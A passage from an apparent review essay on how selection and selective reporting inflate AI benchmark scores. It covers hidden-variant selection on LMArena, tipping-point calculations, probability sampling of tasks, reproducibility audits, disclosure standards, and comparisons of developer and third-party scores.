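where $SE$ is the standard error of one score and $m_k$ is the average maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 tries $m_k$ is about 2.0, so the winner's score is about 2.0 standard errors too high if the tries are independent and 1.3 if their correlation is 0.56.

The 500-task test with a score of 80% had a standard error of 1.8 points. On that test the inflation, in percentage points, would be:

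| Versions tested | Independent scores | Correlation 0.56 | Correlation 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 27 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

The same formula gives a tipping point for a single score. A buyer who needs a true rate of 77% can calculate how many versions would inflate the score by three points. It would take 14 versions if the scores are independent, just over 100 if their correlation is 0.56, and roughly ten million if it is 0.90. The correlation matters far more here than the exact number of versions.

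On the Arena, the intervals for the two identical copies extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. Two independent scores with that error would differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. LMArena is right that the experiment shows only noise, but publishing only the highest score turns that noise into an upward bias. Publishing the better of two such scores would add about 6 points on average, and the best of 27 would add about 21.

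LMArena also has a good case against the simulation. A gain of 100 points from 10 independent versions requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 from 20 requires about 27. Both are well above the noise in the live experiment, so most of the spread would have to come from real differences in quality. Selecting a version that is really better does not introduce bias if the developer then releases it. However, Singh and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that the version on the leaderboard is the one customers can use.

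New votes remove the inflation gradually if the leaderboard keeps counting the old ones. If a version is selected after 2,000 votes, half of the inflation remains after 2,000 new votes and a tenth after 18,000. Discarding the earlier votes at release would remove the inflation immediately. LMArena plans to mark a score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes if the provider tested more than 10 versions in parallel.

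LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 tests is also reasonable. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is a little over 6 points, and the formula gives about 14 points of inflation for independent scores. A fixed benchmark has no such remedy for a lucky score, because its questions stay the same after release.

### How many hidden tries a lead can support

An outsider can see a provider's published score and a rival's score, but not how many sibling versions the provider tested or how alike they were. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate a tipping point, the number of hidden siblings the provider's lead could survive, for each assumption about how alike the siblings were.

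Their model scales the scores so that each has a standard error of 1. The score of sibling $v$ is

$$S_v = \mu_v + \sqrt{\rho_b}\,Z + \sqrt{\rho_w - \rho_b}\,F + \sqrt{1-\rho_w}\,\varepsilon_v.$$

Here $\mu_v$ is the sibling's true ability, $Z$ is luck that affects every model on the test, $F$ is luck that the siblings share, and $\varepsilon_v$ is luck specific to one sibling. Two siblings' scores have correlation $\rho_w$, and a sibling's score has correlation $\rho_b$ with the rival's. The rival's score includes the same $Z$, so $Z$ cancels out of the gap between the sibling's score and the rival's.

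The null hypothesis is that none of the provider's siblings is truly better than the rival. Rejecting it shows that at least one sibling is better, though not necessarily the published one. But Yang and Chen prove that, if the standard error is known, the same test also keeps the overall chance of endorsing a published model that is no better than its rival to 5% or less.

The outsider cannot know the siblings' true abilities, so the test uses the case in which luck is most likely to produce a large lead. This is the case where every sibling is exactly as good as the rival. A worse sibling would be less likely to come out ahead, and a better one would make the null hypothesis false. The calculation first needs the correlation between the siblings' leads over the rival:

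$$r = 1 - \frac{1-\rho_w}{2(1-\rho_b)}.$$

Even siblings with unrelated scores have related leads, because each lead subtracts the same rival's score. If the published lead is $z$ standard errors, the chance that the best of $k$ siblings would lead by at least that much through luck is

$$p_k(z) = \mathbb{E}_H\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{z-\sqrt{r}\,H}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)^{k}\right],$$

where $H$ is the luck that the leads share and $\Phi$ gives the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a value. For a given $H$, the $k$th power is the chance that every sibling's lead stays below $z$. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one reaches $z$, and the formula then averages over $H$.

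For example, a single model has about a 0.5% chance of leading by 2.61 standard errors through luck. If the provider had 27 tries with independent leads, the chance would be about 11%, well above the usual 5% limit. Correlation between the siblings brings it back down. With 27 siblings and a rival correlation of 0.5, the lead needed for significance is:

| Assumed correlation between siblings | Lead needed, in standard errors | Equivalent number of independent tries |
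|---|---|---|
| Identical siblings, or only one try | 1.64 | 1 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |
| 0.707 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| No assumption (Bonferroni correction) | 2.90 | 27 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of tries. It is valid no matter how the tries are related, but it is stricter than necessary when they are similar.

Yang and Chen's sensitivity curve gives the largest $k$ for which $p_k(z)$ is at most 5% at each assumed correlation. A value of 17 at a correlation of 0.56 means that the lead remains significant with up to 17 hidden siblings, if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56. The curve doesn't estimate how many siblings the provider tested. The assumed correlation has to hold for the least similar pair, because a family of near-copies plus one very different version can have a high average correlation, and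 the different version still gives the provider another chance at a lucky score.

The curve addresses one complaint about E-values by showing how the tipping point changes with the correlation, without forcing two unknowns to be equal. The other complaint still applies, because a reader has to decide which correlations are plausible for siblings that nobody outside the company has seen.

### The correlation has to match the ranked score

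Yang and Chen show that hidden selection can matter even when sibling models get mostly the same questions right. They trained five versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 1,319 maths problems from GSM8K. The versions' answers had a correlation of 0.90 when all the questions were pooled.

However, leaderboards often average benchmark scores with equal weight. GSM8K has about a tenth as many questions as MMLU, so its score is noisier and accounts for 91% of the sampling variance of the average. The versions' answers had a correlation of only 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU, so the correlation between their average scores was 0.46. With 27 tries, a correlation of 0.90 implies inflation of about 0.6 standard errors, and 0.46 implies about 1.5.

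The answer also depends on what counts as a fresh draw of the test. The correlation is 0.46 if another draw of MMLU would have new questions in the same 57 subjects. If the subjects could also change, it rises to 0.92. Some subjects are much harder than others for all five versions, so a different mix would move their scores together, and MMLU's share of the variance rises from 9% to 87%. Each figure is correct for a different target population of tasks. An analyst who takes the correlation from one population and the standard error from the other will get a meaningless tipping point.

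Yang and Chen also measured correlations in 12 families of public models, using the average score on six benchmarks. The family averages ran from 0.66 to 0.86, and the least similar pair in any family had a correlation of 0.565. The correlation also depends on how a developer makes its versions. Among the families that Yang and Chen trained themselves, those fine-tuned on example answers had typical correlations between 0.42 and 0.58. The typical correlation was 0.81 in a family trained on preferences between answers, which changed the model much less. Nobody has published the correlation between a leading company's private versions.

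### An audit of 394 leads

Yang and Chen applied the method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 395 models by their average score on six benchmarks. They tested each model's lead over the next model from another provider. Of the 394 leads, 391 were too small to be statistically significant even if the provider had tested only one version. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

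Hidden selection was therefore irrelevant to almost every comparison in the audit. A provider could not support a claim to have beaten the model just below it, which is unsurprising because neighbours in a ranking of 395 models are bound to have similar scores. The leaderboard could still be useful, since models 100 places apart may differ clearly.

The three leads that passed the ordinary test belonged to the top three models. The third-ranked model led by 1.81 standard errors, but that lead is no longer supported if the provider tested three or more versions. The second-ranked model led by 3.26 standard errors, enough to pass the Bonferroni correction for 27 tries. Yang and Chen's formula does not work for this lead at a sibling correlation of 0.56, because the model's correlation with its rival was 0.874, and at that value the formula requires a sibling correlation of at least 0.748.

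The first-ranked model is the case where the assumptions decide the verdict. It led by about one percentage point, or 2.61 standard errors. The table shows how many hidden versions that lead could survive:

| Assumed minimum correlation between siblings | Using the estimated inputs as they stand | Allowing for selection in those inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
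| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

The last column is lower because two inputs to the formula, the winner's correlation with the rival and the standard error of its lead, are estimated from the winner's own answers. A provider that picks the winner from many versions may also have picked one for which these estimates are misleadingly favourable. Yang and Chen therefore replace each estimate with an upper limit that becomes more cautious as the assumed number of versions grows.

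Singh and colleagues documented 27 hidden versions for Meta on the Arena. With that many, the lead survives only if every pair of siblings has a correlation of at least 0.689. Allowing for selection in the correlation with the rival raises this minimum to 0.756, and allowing for it in the standard error as well raises it to 0.849. None of the 12 public families would meet the 0.849 requirement, because their least similar pairs had correlations between 0.565 and 0.792. If the hidden siblings also differed in variance and in correlation with the rival as much as siblings in the most varied public families did, the requirement would be 0.939.

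That makes the first-place claim doubtful if the provider tested 27 versions, but nobody knows whether it did. With five versions and a correlation of 0.56, the claim holds under every adjustment. According to public records, organisations submitted an average of six models to this leaderboard, and only 3.2% submitted 27 or more. These figures don't establish how many versions the provider tested, because an organisation may submit unrelated models or test others in private.

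Treating MMLU's subjects as changeable raises the requirement from 0.689 to 0.861 before the other adjustments. The public families' figures assume fixed subjects, so they are not comparable with 0.861. In the five-version Qwen experiment, the least similar pair had a correlation of 0.91 when the subjects could change. That experiment used only two of the six benchmarks, but it suggests that the siblings' real correlation may rise along with the requirement.

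Some leads are large enough that there is no need to argue about hidden selection. On the leaderboard's second version, the fourth-ranked model led by 3.01 standard errors and passed every test, assuming 27 hidden versions and a correlation of 0.56 between versions' scores. On the Arena, different people vote on each version, and the ratings of sibling versions were almost uncorrelated, so each hidden version requires close to the largest possible correction. Even so, one Arena lead of 3.9 standard errors passed every test.

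### What the method excludes

The calculation assumes that the provider fixed its set of versions before seeing any leaderboard results, but the provider may then choose among them however it likes. The guarantee does not cover a provider that repeatedly submits a model, studies its score and trains a new version to do better on the same test. Such versions can adapt to quirks of the test's questions, and the number of versions doesn't measure how much they adapted.

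The method also does not correct for leaked answers. If all of a provider's siblings trained on the test questions, their true rates on that test would be higher, and the calculation would treat the advantage as real. The method does not cover a developer's choice of which benchmarks to report. It also takes the two models being compared as given, so it does not account for readers' tendency to notice comparisons with striking results.

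The errors in the scores must also be roughly normal. Yang and Chen checked this by taking families whose members were all public, pretending that only the winner was visible, and simulating the selection 100,000 times. For all 12 families, the formula's chance of a lucky lead was at least as high as the simulated one, so the test was conservative. In 18 similar checks on models they had trained, the formula clearly understated the chance once. The scores of the versions in that family varied more than the formula assumed, and allowing for this fixed the problem.

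Yang and Chen also cite Messing's estimate that choosing among 27 versions could inflate an Arena rating by up to 56 points, when the estimate includes variation in judges and prompts. A better-designed evaluation would reduce that to 32 points.

Yang and Chen could not confirm that any provider on the leaderboards they audited had fixed its versions in advance, because no private testing records were available. They also tried to count how many public models each provider had built from the same starting model, which might have suggested a realistic number of siblings. But only 16.2% of the submission records listed a starting model, so 27 remains an assumption taken from one company's tests on a different leaderboard.

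## The case for better test design and disclosure instead of adjustment

Supporters of better test design and disclosure treat adjustment as second best because evaluators have more control than epidemiologists. Correction, bounds and tipping points all start from an existing score. Epidemiologists usually have to work this way because they cannot decide who falls ill or make people take part in a study, but evaluators choose which tasks a model attempts and can often test it again.

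### Drawing tasks with known probabilities

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, recommend choosing tasks by probability sampling, the way survey statisticians choose households. Every task on a list has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. These chances can differ between tasks, because the evaluator can weight the results afterwards.

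Suppose an evaluator has a list of 800 short tasks and 200 long ones but can run only 180. The long tasks are more interesting, so the evaluator randomly draws 100 long tasks and 80 short ones. The model solves 72 short tasks and 30 long ones. The raw success rate is 102/180, or 57%, which is too low because the sample contains too many long tasks.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this. A short task had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so each one drawn stands for 10 tasks on the list. A long task had a 1 in 2 chance, so it stands for 2. The estimate for the whole list is (72 × 10 + 30 × 2)/1,000 = 78%. In general,

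$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks on the list, $S$ is the sample, $y_i$ is 1 if the model solves task $i$ and 0 if it fails, and $\pi_i$ is the task's chance of selection.

When a curator picks the 80 short tasks by judgment, each task's chance of being picked is unknown, so the results can't be weighted by it. If the model solves 72 of them, its true success rate on short tasks is 90% if the curator's choices were unrelated to whether the model could solve a task, but 82% if the curator was twice as likely to pick a task the model could solve as one it couldn't.

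Kawano and colleagues cite a more general result, a 2008 theorem by Geert Molenberghs and others. For any model in which selection depends on the missing outcomes, there is another in which it does not, and the two fit the observed data equally well. So grading more of the curated tasks cannot show which model is right.

To show the harm this can do, Kawano and colleagues used PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations in which people rated 68,371 responses from 1 to 100. The average rating was 81.7 for responses that users chose over the alternatives and 54.1 for the rest. The researchers drew samples in which a chosen response was 0.54 times as likely as a rejected one to appear, then analysed them as if they were random. These samples resemble a review queue full of complaints more than a curated benchmark, but the statistical problem is the same.

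The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the truth far less than 95% of the time. The settings imply a bias of almost 4 points. An interval for one chatbot and one type of conversation would then contain the truth roughly 70% of the time with a tenth of the responses labelled, and roughly 40% with a fifth labelled. Prediction-powered inference does not help, because the labels it uses to measure the judge's error come from the same skewed sample.

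Random sampling did much better in a separate test on 9,324 benchmark questions. Kawano and colleagues drew a tenth of them, about 27 for each of 34 task types, to estimate the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4. Every method they tried produced 95% intervals that contained the true accuracy 93% to 95% of the time. The simple average for a task type was typically off by 8 points. Adding data on how earlier models had done, and pooling information across related task types, reduced the typical error to 6 points. Statistical modelling helps, but with a random sample the estimates approach the true accuracy as more questions are labelled, even if the modelling assumptions are wrong.

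Running one model on a large suite of benchmarks can cost thousands of dollars, so evaluators often curate a small subset of questions and predict the full score from it. Kawano and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, which found that no such method consistently beat the average of a random subset when the new model was more accurate than the models used to build the predictor, as new frontier models normally are.

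### What a higher score is supposed to mean

A random sample makes clear which tasks a score represents, but evaluators also have to decide what success on those tasks says about the model. Jo and Wilson argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already adopted a theory of capability, usually without saying so. Most evaluators treat capability as average success, with every question counting equally. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, instead estimates a hidden ability $\theta$ from

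$$\Pr(\text{correct answer to question } i) = \sigma(a_i\theta - b_i),$$

where $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, $a_i$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Under this theory, a model gets more credit for the same accuracy on harder questions. Other theories describe capability as a set of skills, some of which may depend on others.

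The choice of theory can change the conclusion. Jo and Wilson applied two skill-based theories to the same answers from seven small open models. One theory gave markedly higher scores for social reasoning because it allowed a lack of world knowledge to explain failures on film recommendations.

They also tested how much wording matters. For eight tasks, they compared each model's accuracy on the original questions with its average over 20 rewordings, some of which also changed the order of the options. The two figures differed by up to 15 points. On a rhyming task, one Llama model scored lower with the original wording than with the rewordings, while a Qwen and a Gemma model scored higher. On questions about causation, a smaller Qwen model scored higher than a larger one with the original wording but lower with the rewordings.

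These models had at most 7 billion parameters, so their results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current frontier models. Scores for GPT-4.1 and its smaller version mostly shifted less, by 0 to 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat more on graduate-level science questions. Rewording lets evaluators test whether a score depends on the wording, but it does not reveal the true score, because someone has to choose how to generate the new versions.

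Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators answer four questions:

1. What should a higher score mean?
2. Do the tasks have a structure, such as a set of underlying skills?
3. Which sources of variation, such as wording, settings or earlier conversation, did the evaluator average over, and which did they hold fixed?
4. Does the conclusion survive under other plausible theories of capability?

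Some object that benchmarks are engineering tools, and that a quick average is good enough if it helps developers improve their models. Jo and Wilson accept that use, but reply that people also use the same scores to make claims about progress and safety. Others care only whether a score predicts results in real use. The reply to them is that a clear theory helps specify what the score is meant to predict. Both replies are fair, though a completed card can still contain wrong answers.

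### Can anyone reconstruct a published claim?

Documentation also matters for old results, because a reader who doubts a claim needs the records behind it. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, looked for such records in Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for Inspect, an evaluation framework co-developed by the UK AI Security Institute. They found 129 candidates in one fixed version of the collection and excluded five by rules that ignored results. They excluded four of the five because the tests relied on outside files that could change.

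For each of the remaining 124, they tried to recalculate a historical claim, such as which of two models did better. They searched the code, linked papers and official documentation. They did not accept a new run as a substitute, because a model's new answers don't show what it answered before.

Qin and Tong could replay a claim for 14 evaluations and had to stop for 110. Seven of the stops were among ten evaluations they had drawn at random for closer study. The first obstacle in the other 103 was:

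| First obstacle | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Sources or results that nobody could tie together reliably | 47 |
| No saved outputs from different models on the same tasks | 35 |
| No saved record of the judge's decisions | 9 |
| Other gaps, such as no rule for missing results | 12 |

A stop shows that someone who doubts the claim could not recalculate it from the public sources searched. In many cases the code for running the test was available, but the original results were not. A stop does not show that the benchmark is faulty or the claim false, since the records may exist in private storage. The count covers one version of one collection, so it is not an estimate for AI evaluation as a whole.

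Even when the records survive, the claim may depend on how someone scores them. Of two published runs of a 34-task test called TheAgentCompany, the first scores higher with partial credit, 36% to 22%, but the second solves more tasks completely, five to four.

AgentDojo measures how often attacks on AI agents succeed. Under its published method, attacks succeed 20.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against GPT-4o-mini, so Gemini 2.0 ranks higher. Under a disputed alternative, the rates are 32.0% and 19.7%, which reverses their order. Claude 3.5 has the lowest rate under both methods, so the claim that it ranks first is better supported than the full ranking.

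### Disclosures that replace assumptions

Many of the assumptions that outsiders cannot check concern facts the developer already knows.

| What a reader has to assume | What the developer or evaluator could disclose | What the reader could then do |
|---|---|---|
| The published model was not a lucky pick | Number of variants tested, with their scores | Estimate the inflation from picking the best |
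| Unpublished results resemble published ones | Full list of evaluations run, with scores | Average all the results |
| Rival models received equal effort | Prompts, tools, attempts and computing budgets | Repeat the comparison with equal budgets |
| Nobody chose the analysis after seeing the results | A dated plan, registered in advance | Compare the report with the plan |
| Leaked answers did not raise the score | Results on a private test set | Compare the private and public scores |

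Partial disclosure also helps. A list of the benchmarks a developer ran, even without the scores, would provide the count needed to calculate no-assumption bounds. A count of variants would supply one of the two unknowns in the calculation for hidden selection.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who refine a test as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A reader could then see whether a score rose because the evaluators fixed a misunderstanding or because they kept trying prompts until one worked. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers at journals and conferences ask how many configurations researchers tested and whether they shared the specifications in advance. Researchers who did not register a plan should present their results as exploratory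 or preliminary.

A developer that already has the test could undermine registration by running the model privately and then registering a plan that suits the results. This is harder if an outside body holds the questions.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that third parties keep part of each benchmark private. Suppose an evaluator splits 1,000 tasks at random and publishes half. A later model scores 80% on the public half and 71% on the private half. Because the split was random, the halves do not differ systematically in difficulty, so the 9-point gap (give or take 5 points) estimates how much the model gained from exposure to the public questions. The evaluator can also use the 71% as a score on its own.

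ISED warns that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators may have to withhold a large share of their questions. The US government has launched a program that withholds its test data from models before testing, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The program will start with models that handle images as well as text.

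A drawback of private tests is that outsiders cannot check the questions for errors. When evidence is too sensitive to publish, developers can let a trusted evaluator see it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave non-public information to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and let METR publish its report without their approval. METR acknowledges in the report that some supporting context was removed without marking each omission. *Embedded Assessments* suggests that evaluators state whether such omissions affect their conclusions.

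### A reporting standard, and how well developers meet it

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns many of these requests into a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting on benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Among other things, developers should name the exact model version, describe the elicitation, give the number of runs, and say what result would prove their conclusion wrong and whether they registered that condition in advance. They may leave out dangerous details if an independent body sees those details and provides a statement for the report. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could do well by fully documenting a bad test.

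*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard. For 8 of the 23 criteria, at least one report complied fully, and for another 8, at least one complied partly. No report met the other 7, which included giving full details of elicitation and stating the conditions that would prove a conclusion wrong. On each report's best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Claude report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

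All three reports came out before STREAM existed, so their low marks don't mean the companies broke a promise to follow it. The reports were also among the most detailed available at the time, and other companies probably disclosed less.

A test's format can affect whether a newer model appears better than an older one. On a virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when OpenAI used a format with one correct option per question. When the test's creators used their own harder format, which asks for every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

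*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a project separate from Jo and Wilson's card, covers reporting much more widely, with about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. None of the 635 benchmarks had a link to a preregistered plan. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, which leaves few chances to notice a disagreement.

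When a developer and an outsider had both tested the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders' records included 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers' included 0.0%. Some of these gaps may come from how Reuel and colleagues gathered the data, because leaderboards and conversion software can drop details that a developer published elsewhere. The figures therefore describe only what a reader can easily search, and probably overstate how much developers have never disclosed.

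### Old results and missing lists

Better design cannot repair a score that is already public. A new run might not use the same model, and Qin and Tong treat its results as evidence for a new claim. Supporters can reply that developers may still have the old logs and could release them, but if the logs are gone and the model has been withdrawn, adjustment is the only option. Supporters can also say that new models soon replace old ones, so better rules would cover most of the scores people use within a few years. Both replies depend on developers cooperating, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* concedes that extra demands may make them less willing to take part. Qin and Tong have not measured how many of their 110 stops a better release process would have prevented.

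Another objection is that a probability sample requires a list to draw from, and nobody has a list of all software engineering tasks. Kawano and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the benchmark as the whole population, so their intervals for phi-4 describe its accuracy only on those 9,324 questions. NIST uses statistical models to estimate accuracy on a larger pool of similar questions, and has tried this on 22 models and three benchmarks, but the estimates depend on the benchmark's questions resembling the rest of the pool.

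For many practical decisions, a list to sample from does exist. A company choosing a coding model could draw 200 of last year's bug reports at random and run each candidate on them. A success rate of 80% would then have a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Kawano and colleagues mention that Pinterest already uses daily random samples to estimate how much of its content breaks its rules. Sampling from a list answers the objection by narrowing the claim to how well a model handles last year's bugs. The company would still have to judge how similar next year's bugs will be.

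## Does the choice of which benchmarks to report inflate results?

The four responses disagree first about how much selective reporting inflates results, since adjusting for it is hardly worth the trouble if the effect is small. Arguments about this often confuse whether a published score is accurate with whether the published scores are a fair sample of everything the developer measured. A score is accurate if an outsider who ran the same test on the same model would get about the same figure. If a developer honestly runs 40 benchmarks and announces only its best ten, each published score is accurate, but their average overstates how well the model did across all 40.

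### Checking developers' scores

GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the developer's score with its own:

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Gap in points | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
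| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. Still, six of the eight developer scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and across all eight models the developer scores average 0.7 points higher. Mistral published no GPQA score, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that the company had endorsed. Without that result, six of the seven developer scores are higher, and the average gap is 1.1 points. If each gap were equally likely to be positive or negative, six or more of the seven would be positive about 6% of the time.

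The comparison could easily have missed a small bias. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, the test would flag a developer's score only if it was at least roughly 4 to 6 points too high. Pooling the seven models gives a 95% interval for the average gap of about −0.9 to +3.1 points. The standard errors in Epoch AI's test are also probably too large for this comparison. They partly reflect which questions happen to be in the benchmark, and that variation cancels out of the gap because both parties used the same questions.

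So these developers probably did not inflate their GPQA scores by much, though a point or two is possible. This fits the view of Lawrence Chan, who researches model evaluations. Chan wrote in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024) that companies' specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct, even when their headline claims mislead.

GPQA Diamond leaves a tester few decisions to make because it is a multiple-choice test. Even so, prompts and settings differ between testing libraries, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not one of the eight models. Anthropic had claimed 65%, and Epoch AI attributes the difference to settings.

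Tests of AI agents give testers much more freedom. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch AI's finding that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI said its model o3 could exceed 25% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, but Epoch AI measured about 10% on the released version. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* explains that the higher score probably came from a version with more computing power, and that OpenAI had also published a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. Both scores may be accurate for the conditions in which they were measured.

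A larger comparison, SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), matched 194 pairs of developer and third-party scores. This project from an AI safety research fellowship found a larger gap, with developers' scores 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6). That estimate is best treated as provisional. SPAR's *How We Built This* describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which is hard to reconcile with 5.0. Language models did much of the matching, only 15 benchmarks had enough data, and the project's own audit lists 27 methodological problems. Some of the gap could also come from unequal effort, since a developer usually knows how to get the best performance from its own model.

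Published figures can also change after release. OpenAI changed the reported hallucination rate of its model Astra from 4.2% to 2% on the day of the announcement, as Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found from archived copies of the page. It also changed the previous model's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. The difference between the models shrank from 8.0 to 7.4 percentage points, while the ratio of the previous model's rate to Astra's grew from 2.9 to 4.7. OpenAI said the fixes made the numbers its best estimates.

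Comparisons with rival models are less reliable than the scores themselves. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviews 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights. Twenty-two copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and only eight reran the competing models under one setup. Chan gives an example of a correct score in an unfair comparison. OpenAI announced 88.7% for GPT-4o on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, after prompting it to reason step by step. GPT-4o scored 87.2% with the method used for the other models in the same chart.

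### How much room developers have to choose

None of this is evidence about which scores developers leave out. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted in announcements of 139 models during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most popular, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements they analysed, and the fifteenth most popular in 16.0%. Developers reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created.

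Fragmentation like this gives developers plenty of room to choose which benchmarks to report. Suppose two models are equally good on average over 40 benchmarks, but the gap between them varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 5 points. If one developer reports ten benchmarks chosen in advance, its average lead will be close to zero. If it waits for the results and reports the ten with its largest leads, its average lead will be about 6 points, even though every score is accurate.

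Baack and colleagues' counts could look the same in both cases, so they do not show which is more common. Fragmentation can also have innocent causes. Some of the models generate images, audio or video rather than text, and these need different tests. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out during 2025, too late for some of the releases. The study also left out model cards, the longer technical documents that accompany many releases, so a benchmark missing from an announcement may still have a published score. Even if all 11 developers had reported the same ten benchmarks, they could have chosen ten that made all their models look better than they were.

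Direct evidence of selective reporting is mostly anecdotal. *GardenBench* (2026), a paper on a small daily test of language models, repeats a common worry, which it attributes to earlier researchers, that providers can publish the benchmarks on which a model does well and omit the rest. Chan noticed that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks in Anthropic's earlier announcement of Claude 3, and wondered whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks. These cases show that selective reporting is possible and has probably happened, but they don't show how large it is on average.

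### Publicised and unpublicised benchmarks

The closest thing to a measurement comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

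Ho and colleagues then asked whether models look more capable on the benchmarks that developers publicise:

1. They counted a benchmark as publicised if any of eight developers had ever reported a score on it.
2. They kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so that the two groups would be similarly hard. This left nine publicised benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, and they compared these with the ten others that had the most data.
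3. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group. To put the two estimates on the same scale, they included one benchmark in both groups as an anchor, and repeated the calculation with different anchors.

Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks, which is 2.6 months of progress at 0.55 units a year. The paper gives the difference as a sixth of a year, or two months, which would fit the faster rate of 0.69 units a year it estimates for the period since April 2024.

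An advantage of 0.12 units, or two or three months, could change the ranking if only one developer had it, because the leading models are close together. GPT-5 is only 0.14 units above o3, and the top ten models are within about 0.2 units of each other.

The result could also be due to chance. When Ho and colleagues divided the benchmarks at random, differences this large were common, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the anchor and an average of 0.22. But with so few benchmarks, the test could miss a large effect. Treating the average p-value as the result of a single normal test gives an upper limit on the effect of 0.3 to 0.4 units, or roughly seven to nine months of progress.

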